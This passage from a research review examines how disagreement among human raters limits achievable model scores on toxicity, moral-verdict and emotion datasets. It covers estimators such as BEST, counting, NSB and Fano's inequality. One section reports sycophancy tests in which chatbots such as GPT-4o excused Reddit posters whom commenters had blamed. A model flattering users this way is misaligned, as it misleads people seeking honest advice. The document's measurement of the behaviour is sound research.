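Yadav also shows how little standard practice has changed. The study uses the raters' toxic shares to measure disagreement, but still ranks models by their ROC AUC against the majority label. The best of 14 leading general-purpose models from 2026 scored 0.905. The test had only 56 comments, chosen to cover the whole range from harmless to toxic, so that score is not comparable with the 0.973 from 2021. The score also doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.095 comes from mistakes on clear comments and how much from close votes.

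### Inconsistency that repeated questions miss

A repeated question divides answers into stable and unstable ones, but a stable answer can still be a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from psychology and survey research to separate four sources of variation in labels. They illustrate each with two imaginary raters who judge a remark for offensiveness twice:

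- **Interpretive differences.** One rater finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, and the other finds it inoffensive both times. Each stands by the answer.
- **Ambiguity in the item.** "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic. Both raters change their answers, and neither can settle on one.
- **Between-person error.** Both raters think sarcasm is offensive, but one of them misses it in "Whatever you say, boss" on both occasions.
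- **Within-person error.** Both raters consider "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" inoffensive, but one of them marks it as offensive the first time, through tiredness or distraction.

Gordon and colleagues' correction removes within-person error and some of the wavering caused by ambiguity. It doesn't remove between-person error, because a rater who always misses sarcasm gives the same label each time. On the "boss" remark, the method would record two different primary labels and lower the ceiling on scores, even though the raters share a standard and might agree after a short explanation.

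Separating slips from stable opinions requires asking raters for their reasons. Chew and colleagues used a dataset that includes such reasons, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024). For 500 pairs of sentences, four raters judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 once Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped answers that the same rater later rejected, and to 0.69 when they also counted the other raters' objections. The rise to 0.50 is the better guide to slips, because the other raters may have rejected some sincere minority readings.

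Chew and colleagues then examined what predicted errors, using two definitions. The first counted an answer as an error if it departed from the group's consensus. Under this definition, the sentence pair mattered most, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. A strong link was almost inevitable, however, because the researchers inferred ambiguity from the raters' own labels. The second definition counted an answer as an error if the rater later rejected it. These errors depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the pair, and their odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. People tended to stand by their reading of an ambiguous pair even when others had read it differently.

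Chew and colleagues conclude from this, and from a further analysis of who accepted whose answers, that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. The evidence for this broad conclusion is thin. There were only four raters, so one unusually self-critical person could produce much of the difference between them. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two raters may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training. The raters' task was logical inference, and the examples of offensiveness are only illustrations. Nobody has yet run the full analysis on a social judgment.

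### How often people contradict themselves

More recent measurements of self-disagreement on social labels vary widely. Abercrombie and colleagues found 74.4% self-agreement on offensive tweets, almost the same as the 74.5% that an earlier study by the same lead researcher found for hate speech. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, the tweet raters' 25.6% self-disagreement corresponds to a flip probability of about 15%. This is similar to the probability for the most contested Jigsaw comments, and the tweets were contested too.

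The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between raters on the tweets came from flips. Two raters with the same primary label would match 74.4% of the time, and two with different primary labels would match 25.6% of the time. The observed agreement was 68.3%, which is consistent with about 87% of pairs sharing a primary label. Without the flips, disagreement would then fall from about 32% to about 13%. On the 6–4 Jigsaw comment, the correction cuts the chance that two raters disagree only from 48% to 45%. Raters contradicted themselves at similar rates in the two cases, but on the tweets they disagreed with one another only slightly more often than with themselves. The tweet calculation is only an indication because it assumes the same flip probability for all 16 raters and 50 tweets, but it suggests that slips and wavering can account for more than half of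 the disagreement on some offensive-language data.

A test of toxicity detection in French, *ToxiFrench* (2025), had far more consistent labels. Its main rater relabelled 500 comments and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time, while a second rater agreed with the main rater about 90% of the time overall. The sample was not restricted to contested comments, and the main rater could answer "maybe" and did so nearly 10% of the time.

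*ToxiFrench* mistakenly treats the 90% agreement between two raters as an upper limit for any classifier on the dataset. If the two raters are interchangeable and the answers are yes or no, the ceiling under random-rater scoring is between 90% and about 95%. If the answer key is the main rater's labels alone, a model that had learned that person's opinions perfectly would be wrong only when the rater slipped, a little over 1% of the time.

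Slips may also change the answer key. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and the mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also overturn some close votes, so inconsistency does not account for all of the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues also measured consistency across similar prompts rather than repeated ones, and a rater may have good reasons for treating two similar prompts differently.

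Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters slipped more often in one direction than the other, but the deconvolution formula assumes that a rater is as likely to flip from toxic to non-toxic as the reverse. If tired raters mostly miss toxicity, slips no longer cancel out in a close vote, and the sharpened shares will understate how many people find the comment toxic. Researchers could detect this bias from repeated answers by estimating the two flip probabilities separately, but Gordon and colleagues used a single one. Researchers who later applied their noise removal to emotion labels had to decide whether assuming equal flip probabilities suited their data too.

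Some people may also have no primary label to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having a settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a fact-checker who gives an article two different verdicts may have focused on different parts of it each time, and might accept either verdict from a model. Their method counts one of those verdicts as wrong, so even a correctly computed ceiling is too low for people who would accept both.

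## Moral verdicts on Reddit: estimating the best possible score

Gordon and colleagues corrected vote shares for slips but treated the corrected shares as exact. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share. A 6–4 vote could easily come from a population that splits 75–25 or one that splits 45–55. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, built an estimator that accounts for this uncertainty.

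The data came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they had and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information to judge. One poster had shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven voters sided with the poster.

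Lourie and colleagues extracted 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes, with a median of eight per anecdote. They also made a simpler dataset by randomly pairing short descriptions of actions from the anecdotes' titles. For each of 10,000 pairs, at least five crowdworkers chose which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

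### How the estimator works

The estimator is called BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. It has four steps:

1. Assume that each anecdote has true shares, the proportions in which the whole community would give each verdict. Nobody knows these shares. The collected votes are independent random draws from them.
2. Assume that the true shares vary from one anecdote to the next according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter per verdict. Small parameters mean that most anecdotes are nearly unanimous, and large ones mean that most have similar splits. Choose the parameters that make the vote counts in the whole dataset most probable. This fitted distribution is the prior.
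3. For each anecdote, add its vote counts to the parameters. The result is the posterior, a new Dirichlet distribution that shows which true shares are plausible given the votes.
4. Draw a set of shares from each posterior, treat them as the oracle's predictions, and score them against the actual votes. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

Suppose an item has two possible verdicts and a 3–1 vote. A flat prior, used here for simplicity, sets both parameters to 1, so every split is equally likely beforehand. Adding the votes gives parameters of 4 and 2. The expected share for the leading verdict is then 4/6, or 67%, a more cautious estimate than the raw 75%.

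Under majority scoring, the oracle is right if the verdict that leads among these four voters also leads in the whole community. With parameters of 4 and 2, the probability is 26/32, or 0.81. A second item with a 4–0 vote has parameters of 5 and 1 and a probability of 31/32, or 0.97. The oracle's expected accuracy on the two items is therefore 0.89. The online calculator on the Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?* fits a prior to the same votes and gives 0.888.

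The prior matters more in the calculator's other example, where the votes are 3–2 and 0–5. A flat prior gives 0.82, but the calculator's fitted prior gives 0.76. Seven of the ten votes went to the second verdict, so the fitted prior favors that verdict, which makes the first verdict's 3–2 lead less convincing.

For cross-entropy, the oracle predicts the shares themselves. On the 3–1 item, the average penalty under the posterior is 0.45 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) for each vote for the leading verdict and 1.28 for the dissenting vote. The expected score is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.66. Treating 75–25 as the exact truth would give 0.56, which is too low a floor because the oracle's shares don't always match the four votes collected.

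Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, where they knew the oracle's real score. When the simulated votes imitated those on the anecdotes, the estimate was off by at most 0.6%. The largest error, 3.1%, was for F1 with only three votes per item, where bias is a known danger. A third test drew the true shares from a mixture of distributions, which breaks the Dirichlet assumption, and the error was at most 1.1%. None of the tests simulated voters influencing one another, as they can on Reddit.

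### How much of the error was disagreement

Lourie and colleagues trained two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), on the votes. The table shows the version with the best cross-entropy on each test. For F1, the irreducible share is 1 minus the oracle's score, divided by 1 minus the model's score.

| | Anecdotes: macro F1 | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Paired actions: macro F1 | Paired actions: cross-entropy |
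|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| Oracle, estimated by BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |
| Irreducible share | 42% | 72% | 71% | 88% |

About 72% of the model's cross-entropy on the anecdotes was disagreement that no model could remove, but the model was still far from the best possible score. A forecast that ignored the text and always gave the forum's overall verdict shares would have a cross-entropy of roughly 1.13. The lowest achievable score was 0.742, and the model reached 1.030, about a quarter of the way there from 1.13. On the paired actions, a constant 50–50 forecast scores 0.693, and the model covered 65% of the distance from that to the lowest achievable score. The model's much better performance on these short descriptions of single acts fits Lourie and colleagues' view that its main difficulty was following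 complicated stories.

The 88% for paired actions partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They paired the actions at random, so raters often had to compare unrelated actions, neither of which was clearly worse. The researchers also gave 20 of the pairs to 1,000 more people and looked for a few underlying traits that would predict their choices, but the traits explained little. If people had divided into groups with consistent moral views, a rater's other answers would have predicted their choices better.

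People score below the oracle on both tests, as individual raters normally do. The irreducible share is lower under F1 than under cross-entropy because F1 uses the majority label, so a split vote lowers the oracle's score only when the votes happened to favor the verdict that is less popular overall.

The oracle's F1 is also not a strict upper bound. The oracle always picks the likeliest verdict, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the best strategy for every measure. It is not the best for macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five verdicts, so "need more information", with 2.1% of the votes, counts as much as "the other party is wrong", with 54.4%. A model can raise its macro F1 by sometimes guessing a rare verdict when another is likelier.

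A model can beat the oracle's macro F1 while getting fewer verdicts right. Suppose there are 100 anecdotes and only two verdicts. On 90 of them "other" is certain to win the vote, and on the remaining ten "nobody" has a 40% chance of winning. The oracle answers "other" every time and is right on about 96 anecdotes, but its F1 for "nobody" is zero, so its macro F1 is 0.49. A model that answers "nobody" on the ten doubtful anecdotes is right on only about 94, but its macro F1 is 0.77. The best reachable F1 on the real anecdotes is therefore probably above 0.707, and the irreducible share below 42%. Cross-entropy does not have this problem, because the true shares are the best possible prediction.

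### What the votes measure

BEST assumes that people vote independently. The forum's reply box is above the other comments, but users can scroll down and read them first. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much seeing other people's verdicts could matter. They had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the forum, showed some of them how Reddit users had split, and then asked again. Of those who saw the split, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of a control group. The figure was 27.3% among people who learned that they were in the minority.

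These people had already committed to a verdict, and some lost confidence without switching sides. Still, the result makes it likely that early comments influence later ones. If they do, the votes are more lopsided than people's independent opinions, and BEST overestimates how much people agree. The estimated floor of 0.742 would then be too low, because no model could predict the outcome from the text where chance decided which verdict got ahead first.

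Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the software that classified the comments. In a hand-checked sample, 9% of the comments it had classified as blaming the author did not. Like human slips, these misreadings raise the minimum possible error, but better software could remove them.

Another difficulty is that the number of votes varies enormously between posts. Chen and colleagues started from 102,998 posts, and fewer than one in ten had 50 or more usable verdicts. BEST assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdicts, but a post may attract many votes because it is outrageous or divisive. Verdicts on obscure posts would then follow a different pattern from verdicts on popular ones, and a single prior for the whole dataset would fit some posts badly. A poor fit matters most for posts with few votes, because they depend most on the prior.

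Finally, the voters are people who chose to comment, and the ceiling applies only to them. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* that the backgrounds of Reddit users are unknown and that Americans dominate most forums. They built a Danish test from 3,023 dilemmas that listeners sent to a long-running radio programme. Its reference answers come from panels, usually of three guests, who may avoid controversial opinions on air.

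### Newer models on the same forum

Researchers now usually give the forum's posts to general-purpose models without training them on the votes. They also use new samples and different scoring rules, so their results cannot be added to the table above.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to SCRUPLES. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 verdicts each, and reworded the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them. For each dilemma, they asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the poster's behavior acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the best Claude models. Models matched people well where people agreed, but where people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' gap rose to 0.34,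 often because they kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable".

Part of that 0.34 is sampling noise. With 32 human and 32 model verdicts on an evenly split dilemma, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10, even if the model's true shares matched the human shares exactly. A model that never varied its answer would have a gap of 0.5. So most of the error on these dilemmas can be removed, and Russo and colleagues removed much of it without retraining the models. They prompted the models with values that people tend to cite on each topic, which improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%.

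Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, excluded most disagreement by keeping only posts on which at least 70% of voters agreed. They then changed the genders of the people involved in these 11,270 posts. GPT-5 mini blamed the poster in 18% of cases, while a version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 4%. Changing a gender reversed between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Split votes cannot explain those reversals, because the conflict stayed the same. The filter makes such findings easier to interpret, but it excludes the disputes where people are most likely to want advice.

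### Sycophancy tests with the forum as answer key

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. It is hard to measure in personal advice, where there is no correct answer to compare with. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, used the forum's verdicts as a substitute. They took 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the author and 2,000 whose top comment did not, and counted it as sycophancy when a model excused an author from the first group. These are the results when models had to choose between two verdicts:

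| Model | Excused authors whom the top comment blamed | Blamed authors whom the top comment excused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 68% |
| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% | 66% |

Cheng and colleagues note that even Gemini misclassified nearly one in five socially inappropriate cases as acceptable. But ordinary commenters also excuse some of these posters. In Russo and colleagues' dilemmas, majorities are spread almost evenly from narrow to near-unanimous, which implies an average majority of about 75%. If the posts in the sycophancy test are similar, a random commenter would disagree with the majority about a quarter of the time. By that rough standard, the average model is still too lenient, since it excuses 44% of the blamed posters, but Gemini is harsher than the commenters.

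Random disagreement around the forum's verdicts should produce errors in both directions. But it was ten times as common for GPT-4o to excuse an author the forum had blamed as to blame one the forum had excused. Split votes are unlikely to explain so large a difference, though they may explain part of it, because the forum leans towards excusing authors and the posts it condemns could be more contested.

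A model can excuse few authors simply by blaming everybody, so a low rate of excusing them is not enough on its own. When Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct, even critical, advice, Llama 4 Scout excused 8% of the authors whom the top comment had blamed, down from 34%. But it also blamed 77% of the authors whom the top comment had excused, up from 38%, and its accuracy fell.

Later work has kept the same answer key. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer replies that everyone affected by a conflict could accept, with the model itself playing those people. The share of blamed posters whom the model excused fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. The researchers set the target at 0% for these posts, but for general advice questions they used the rate at which people endorse the user. The human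 rate would suit the forum's posts better too. If 40% of commenters excused a poster, a model that agrees with them still counts as failing under a target of zero. How much of the remaining 34.1% reflects such agreement is unknown.

Researchers differ on whether to treat these posts as having a clear verdict. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also uses posts from the forum to study sycophancy, but describes them as typically lacking a clear consensus. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) selects 600 highly divided posts and calculates a single verdict for each.

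A model's own verdict can be as unstable as the forum's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reanalysed the 2,000 posts whose authors were blamed and compared each model's forced choice with the verdict an LLM judge inferred from its free-form reply. The two matched only 72.1% of the time (kappa 0.43). A measured rate of sycophancy therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the voters.

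Two design changes make the tests less dependent on the majority. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the forum's verdict only to select posts, then measures how often replies validate the author, avoid being direct or accept the author's framing. It also scores human replies with the same LLM judge, so the baseline is the human rate rather than zero.

The other change is to tell the same conflict from both sides. A model that excuses whichever party is speaking contradicts itself, regardless of the forum's verdict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs. On similar pairs, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training cut the rate of excusing both parties from 62.9% to 26.6%. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behavior in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

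Excusing both parties can be consistent, however. In SCRUPLES, 8.9% of the votes were for "nobody is wrong", and a model that would give this verdict has to excuse both narrators if its only options are to blame or excuse. The prompt in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes all five of the forum's verdicts, which would let an evaluator distinguish a "nobody is wrong" verdict from flattery.

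## Emotion labels: how far the ceiling depends on the estimator

Lourie and colleagues had a median of eight verdicts per anecdote, but emotion datasets often have only about three labels per text. With so few labels, the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the statistical method. Inoshita measured this dependence, mainly on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments.

For *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), three raters read each of about 58,000 comments and chose one or more of 27 emotions, such as gratitude, annoyance and grief, or "neutral". If no two of them shared a label, two more raters judged the comment. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and they saw neither the comment's author nor its forum. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but three or more did on only 31%. A language model trained on the labels reached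 an average F1 of 0.46, which Demszky and colleagues said left much room for improvement. Inoshita asks how much improvement is possible.

### Why three votes mislead

Suppose 60% of raters would call a comment amused and 40% would call it annoyed. Under random-rater scoring, no model can have an error below 0.40 on it. If three people rate the comment, they all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and simple counting then puts the lowest possible error at 0. Otherwise they split 2–1, and counting gives 0.33. Both estimates are too low, and on average they come to 0.24.

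The gap shrinks with more raters, as the average rises to 0.30 with five and 0.395 with 50. On a 90–10 comment, even three raters give 0.09 on average, against a true value of 0.10, so counting is inaccurate mainly on contested comments.

Collecting more comments with three raters each doesn't settle where the ceiling is. Suppose raters in general would split 95–5 on half the comments in a yes/no dataset and 60–40 on the other half. The lowest reachable error is then 0.225. Three raters will be unanimous on 57% of the comments, and counting the votes that disagree with each comment's majority gives an estimate of 0.144. In a second dataset, where raters would split about 83–17 on every comment, three raters are also unanimous on 57%, but the lowest reachable error is 0.174. If "yes" and "no" lead equally often, the votes from the two datasets look identical, however many comments there are.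 Any single number for the ceiling therefore depends on an assumption about how ambiguity varies between comments.

Five votes per comment would distinguish these two datasets, since raters would be unanimous on 43% of comments in the first and 38% in the second. GoEmotions doesn't allow this check because the extra raters saw only comments on which the first three had no label in common, so comments with three matching votes never got a fourth.

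### Direct estimates of the lowest error

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) studied simple counting for tasks with two labels. Their estimator takes the smaller of the two labels' shares for each item and averages it over all items. It needs neither a model nor the items themselves. The estimate is right on average if the shares are exact, but it is generally biased if they are counted from a few votes.

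*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the count is, on average, never above the true lowest error, so any bias is downward. It also shows that doubling the number of raters halves the upper limit on the bias for clear items, but that the bias shrinks more slowly for evenly split ones. For a set of 10,000 photographs with about 50 raters each, the paper's formula limits the bias to 0.003. The earlier formula allowed 0.557, which is larger than the lowest error itself can be.

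Ishida and colleagues sorted those photographs into two groups, such as animals and artefacts, and found that a strong image model made fewer errors than their estimated minimum, which should be impossible. They had scored the model against the original labels, which started from internet searches for each category, but had estimated the minimum from the labels of the 50 raters, who judged tiny, blurred versions and disagreed more. When they scored the model against the raters' labels, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

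Ushio and colleagues tried to correct such mismatches by recalibrating the shares against the real answer key, but warned that good calibration is not enough. If half the items are positive, a forecast of 50% for every item is perfectly calibrated, yet it implies a lowest possible error of 0.5 even when the two classes never overlap and the true value is zero. They proved that isotonic calibration, a standard method, converges on the true value as long as the distorted shares still put the items in the correct order. With only three votes per comment, that order isn't guaranteed, because a comment that would split people 60–40 and one that would split them 95–5 can both get a 3–0 vote.

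### The range between counting and NSB

Inoshita gives a range for each estimate of the lowest possible error. Simple counting sets the lower end, and NSB, a method for small samples named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, sets the upper end. NSB starts by assuming that every degree of ambiguity is about equally likely, so after three matching votes it still leaves a good chance that other raters would have disagreed. If most comments are in fact clear, NSB overstates the ambiguity.

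An empirical Bayes estimate falls between the two. It fits a prior to the whole dataset, as BEST does. Inoshita found that BEST's single Dirichlet distribution could not represent both the near-unanimous comments and the divided ones, and replaced it with a mixture of several. For a version of GoEmotions with seven classes (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral), the mixture has one component per class, for comments that nearly all raters assign to that class, and an eighth for comments that divide raters.

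In the invented dataset with 95–5 and 60–40 comments, such a blend gives a 3–0 vote an expected lowest error of 0.14 instead of zero, because the vote has a 25% chance of coming from a 60–40 comment. A 2–1 vote gets 0.34. The average over all the comments is the correct 0.225, but only because the calculation assumed the right mixture of comments.

Inoshita tested all three methods on simulated data where the lowest possible error was known to be 0.261. With three raters per item, counting's estimate was 0.072 too low, NSB's was 0.064 too high and the empirical Bayes estimate was 0.001 too high. The test favored the empirical Bayes method because the simulated shares came from the family of distributions it assumes. Even so, its 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 75 of 100 runs.

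On the real comments with seven classes, counting gives 0.258, empirical Bayes 0.379 and NSB 0.391. With four classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral), the empirical Bayes estimate was expected to fall between the counting and NSB estimates but did not, so Inoshita bases claims on those two and treats empirical Bayes only as a reference point.

### Separate raters, noise and a rule for claims

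An oracle that gives the majority answer of three raters and is then scored on those same three votes will look better than any real model could. On the 60–40 comment, its error would be 0.24. To avoid this, Inoshita uses some of a comment's raters to estimate the ceiling and the others to score the classifier. With three raters, two are used for the ceiling and one for scoring. This removes the circularity, but the ceiling estimate, which needed more raters, is left with an average of only 2.3 per comment.

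The next step is to remove noise. Gordon and colleagues could measure slips because some people had answered the same question twice. Inoshita instead infers slips from each rater's record, assuming that raters usually give a considered label and otherwise a random one. A rater whose labels often differ from what the other labels would predict gets a high noise rate.

A model that treats every label as either considered or random may count some systematic differences between raters as noise. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) found such differences when it compared GoEmotions raters with others who had judged the same comments. Most raters chose about as many labels as their colleagues, but one chose almost two more per comment on average. Raters also separated similar emotions differently. Some combined anger and annoyance more often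 than their general habits would predict, but kept another pair of emotions apart.

The noise estimates can also be too high. Inoshita simulated as many raters as GoEmotions has, with an average noise rate of 0.212, and the method estimated 0.375. It ranked the raters well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, but couldn't separate noise from small-sample variation until each comment had 15 raters. Removing noise should make comments look less ambiguous, but with the empirical Bayes and NSB estimators it sometimes made them look more ambiguous. Inoshita attributes this to an interaction between noise removal and the small-sample corrections.

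Because of these problems, Inoshita requires any claim about the irreducible share to hold at the low end of both the range of methods and the 95% confidence interval, with four classes as well as seven, and after noise removal combined with simple counting. That last combination gives the smallest share because both steps lower the estimated ambiguity. Inoshita gives only a range for any result that does not meet these conditions.

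### What Fano's inequality adds

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns uncertainty about a label into a minimum error for any predictor. If a comment has K possible labels and its label distribution has an entropy of H bits, then the error e must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. The inequality holds for every model that predicts from the text, including ones that nobody has built yet.

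Fano's inequality often gives a weak lower bound on the error. The 60–40 comment has an entropy of 0.97 bits. With seven classes, the bound is only about 0.145, although the exact minimum error is 0.40. The bound is low because the formula allows for uncertainty spread thinly over all the other labels. With two labels, the last term disappears and the bound is exactly 0.40.

Inoshita therefore uses 1 minus the largest share for the main results, as Lourie and colleagues do for their oracle. Fano's inequality gives another way to calculate a minimum error, using entropy. It also links two scoring rules, because the entropy that limits the error under random-rater scoring is also the lowest possible cross-entropy under distribution scoring. The shortage of raters is still a problem, because the entropy has to be estimated from the same few votes. For the 60–40 comment, estimates from three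 raters average 0.66 bits, while the true entropy is 0.97 bits.

### One classifier, five answers

The main classifier is a public version of RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions. Scored against the raters that Inoshita had set aside, it has an error of 0.388 with seven classes. The irreducible share of that error depends on the method:

| How the lowest error is estimated | Irreducible share |
|---|---|
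| Simple counting, noise removed | 0.386 |
| Simple counting | about 0.52 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.992 |
| NSB | about 1.00 |
| Highest estimate after noise removal | about 1.03 |

The classifier and its answers are the same in every row. According to the first method, a better model could remove more than half of the error, but according to the third, it could remove almost none. A share above 1 is impossible if the ceiling is right. Inoshita treats such a share as a warning that the estimate is too high or that the classifier has seen the test labels, rather than as superhuman performance.

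The only claim that satisfies the rule is that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. This figure comes from the lowest result, 0.3375, across several noise-removal settings and random splits of the raters. The confidence intervals for the main results extend about 0.02 on either side, so a similar interval around the lowest result would reach down to roughly 0.32.

The 33% leaves out the error caused by raters' slips, which no model can predict. Inoshita removes these slips from the ceiling but still scores the classifier against votes that contain them. The raw count is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much a better model would gain on these labels. It is too low on average, so it is already a cautious estimate. Over all the raters it gives 0.258, which is 66% of the classifier's error. This assumes that the test comments are typical of the collection and that the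 raters are interchangeable, but it requires no guess about how ambiguity is distributed. The 33% is more useful to someone deciding whether more careful raters would help, because part of the remaining error could come from the raters.

Inoshita's simulations also suggest that 33% is far too low as a best guess. In a simulation that imitated the real dataset, simple counting after noise removal put the lowest possible error at 21.6%, when the true value was 37.3%.

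### Grief, neutral and the choice of labels

For the full set of 28 labels, Inoshita treats each label as a separate yes/no question, such as whether the rater chose grief. The lowest reachable errors range from 0.003 for grief to 0.218 for neutral, with 0.083 for approval, 0.062 for annoyance and 0.036 for anger. The average is 0.037 with a version of the empirical Bayes method and 0.112 with NSB. It is 0.027 with each of the other three methods, which are Ishida and colleagues' direct estimator, simple counting and a simplified version of Ushio and colleagues' method.

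Inoshita describes the labels with the smallest errors as rare and high in agreement, but Demszky and colleagues found that grief and nervousness had the lowest agreement of all the emotions. The error for grief is tiny because raters chose it in only about 0.3% of their judgments. A model that never answers "grief" is wrong about 0.3% of the time, which is as good as the estimated best, so the figure is weak evidence of whether anyone can recognise grief in a comment.

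Neutral is a common label, and raters often disagree about it. They chose it in 26.2% of judgments, so a model that never predicted it would have an error of 0.262, and the best possible model would only reduce that to 0.218. The instructions may be partly responsible, because Demszky and colleagues told raters to choose neutral if they weren't certain that the comment expressed any emotion. The label therefore covers both comments that seemed to have no emotion and comments the rater was unsure about. Raters could also mark a comment as very unclear, and Öhman and colleagues found that individual raters did this in anywhere from none to about 13% of their judgments. Separate labels for no emotion and uncertainty could change the ceiling even if the models and raters stayed the same.

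Merging labels also changes the ceiling. In each of the six pairs of neighboring emotions that Öhman and colleagues examined, such as joy and excitement or sadness and grief, both emotions fall into the same class in the seven-class version. If one rater says "sadness" and another says "grief", their disagreement on the full list therefore becomes agreement after the merge.

Forcing raters to give a single answer can add disagreement. Öhman and colleagues had research assistants label the emotions in Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, with up to three emotions per passage. The two who did most of the labeling listed the same emotion first on 42% of passages, but shared at least one emotion on 62%. Random-rater scoring with one label each would count many of those overlapping answers as disagreements.

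### Offensiveness, irony and a second emotion dataset

Inoshita repeated the calculation with other public classifiers on three more datasets. The conservative share uses simple counting, after noise removal where that was possible:

| Task | Classifier's error | Conservative share | Empirical Bayes share | NSB share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 0.332 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Irony | 0.388 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
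| Emotion (BRIGHTER) | 0.275 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The conservative shares are similar to the one for GoEmotions, but these classifiers, unlike the GoEmotions one, had not been trained on the datasets they were tested on. For BRIGHTER, a multilingual collection of which Inoshita used the English part, the classifier was the GoEmotions one with its labels mapped to six broader categories. A model trained for each task would probably have a smaller error and therefore a larger irreducible share.

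Noise removal matters most for irony. Before noise removal, the lowest reachable error by simple counting is 0.206 for irony and 0.173 for offensiveness. Afterwards the two are almost equal, at 0.139 and 0.137. Inoshita concludes that much of the raw disagreement is noise, but with about five raters per item, some of the drop could again be due to sampling error.

BRIGHTER shows that the two estimates can be closer when there are more raters. Its English texts have 8.5 ratings each on average. When the question is whether an emotion is present, counting gives a lowest error of 0.116 and NSB gives 0.149, a gap of only 0.033. The data don't identify individual raters, so Inoshita could neither remove noise nor set raters aside. The conservative share of 0.42 therefore comes from raw votes and is not strictly comparable with the other two.

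BRIGHTER's lowest error rises to between 0.173 and 0.221 when the question is how strong the emotion is, on a scale from 0 to 3. Öhman and colleagues separated disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength in the same texts. Raters disagreed much more about whether fear or anxiety was present than about whether anger was. Among raters who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength varied little between emotions.

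### Would a stronger model do better?

Inoshita compared five models on the seven-class task:

| Model | Error | Conservative share | Empirical Bayes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 0.382 | 0.392 | 1.009 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.997 |
| RoBERTa | 0.388 | 0.386 | 0.992 |
| BERT, second version | 0.419 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given eight examples | 0.526 | 0.285 | 0.732 |

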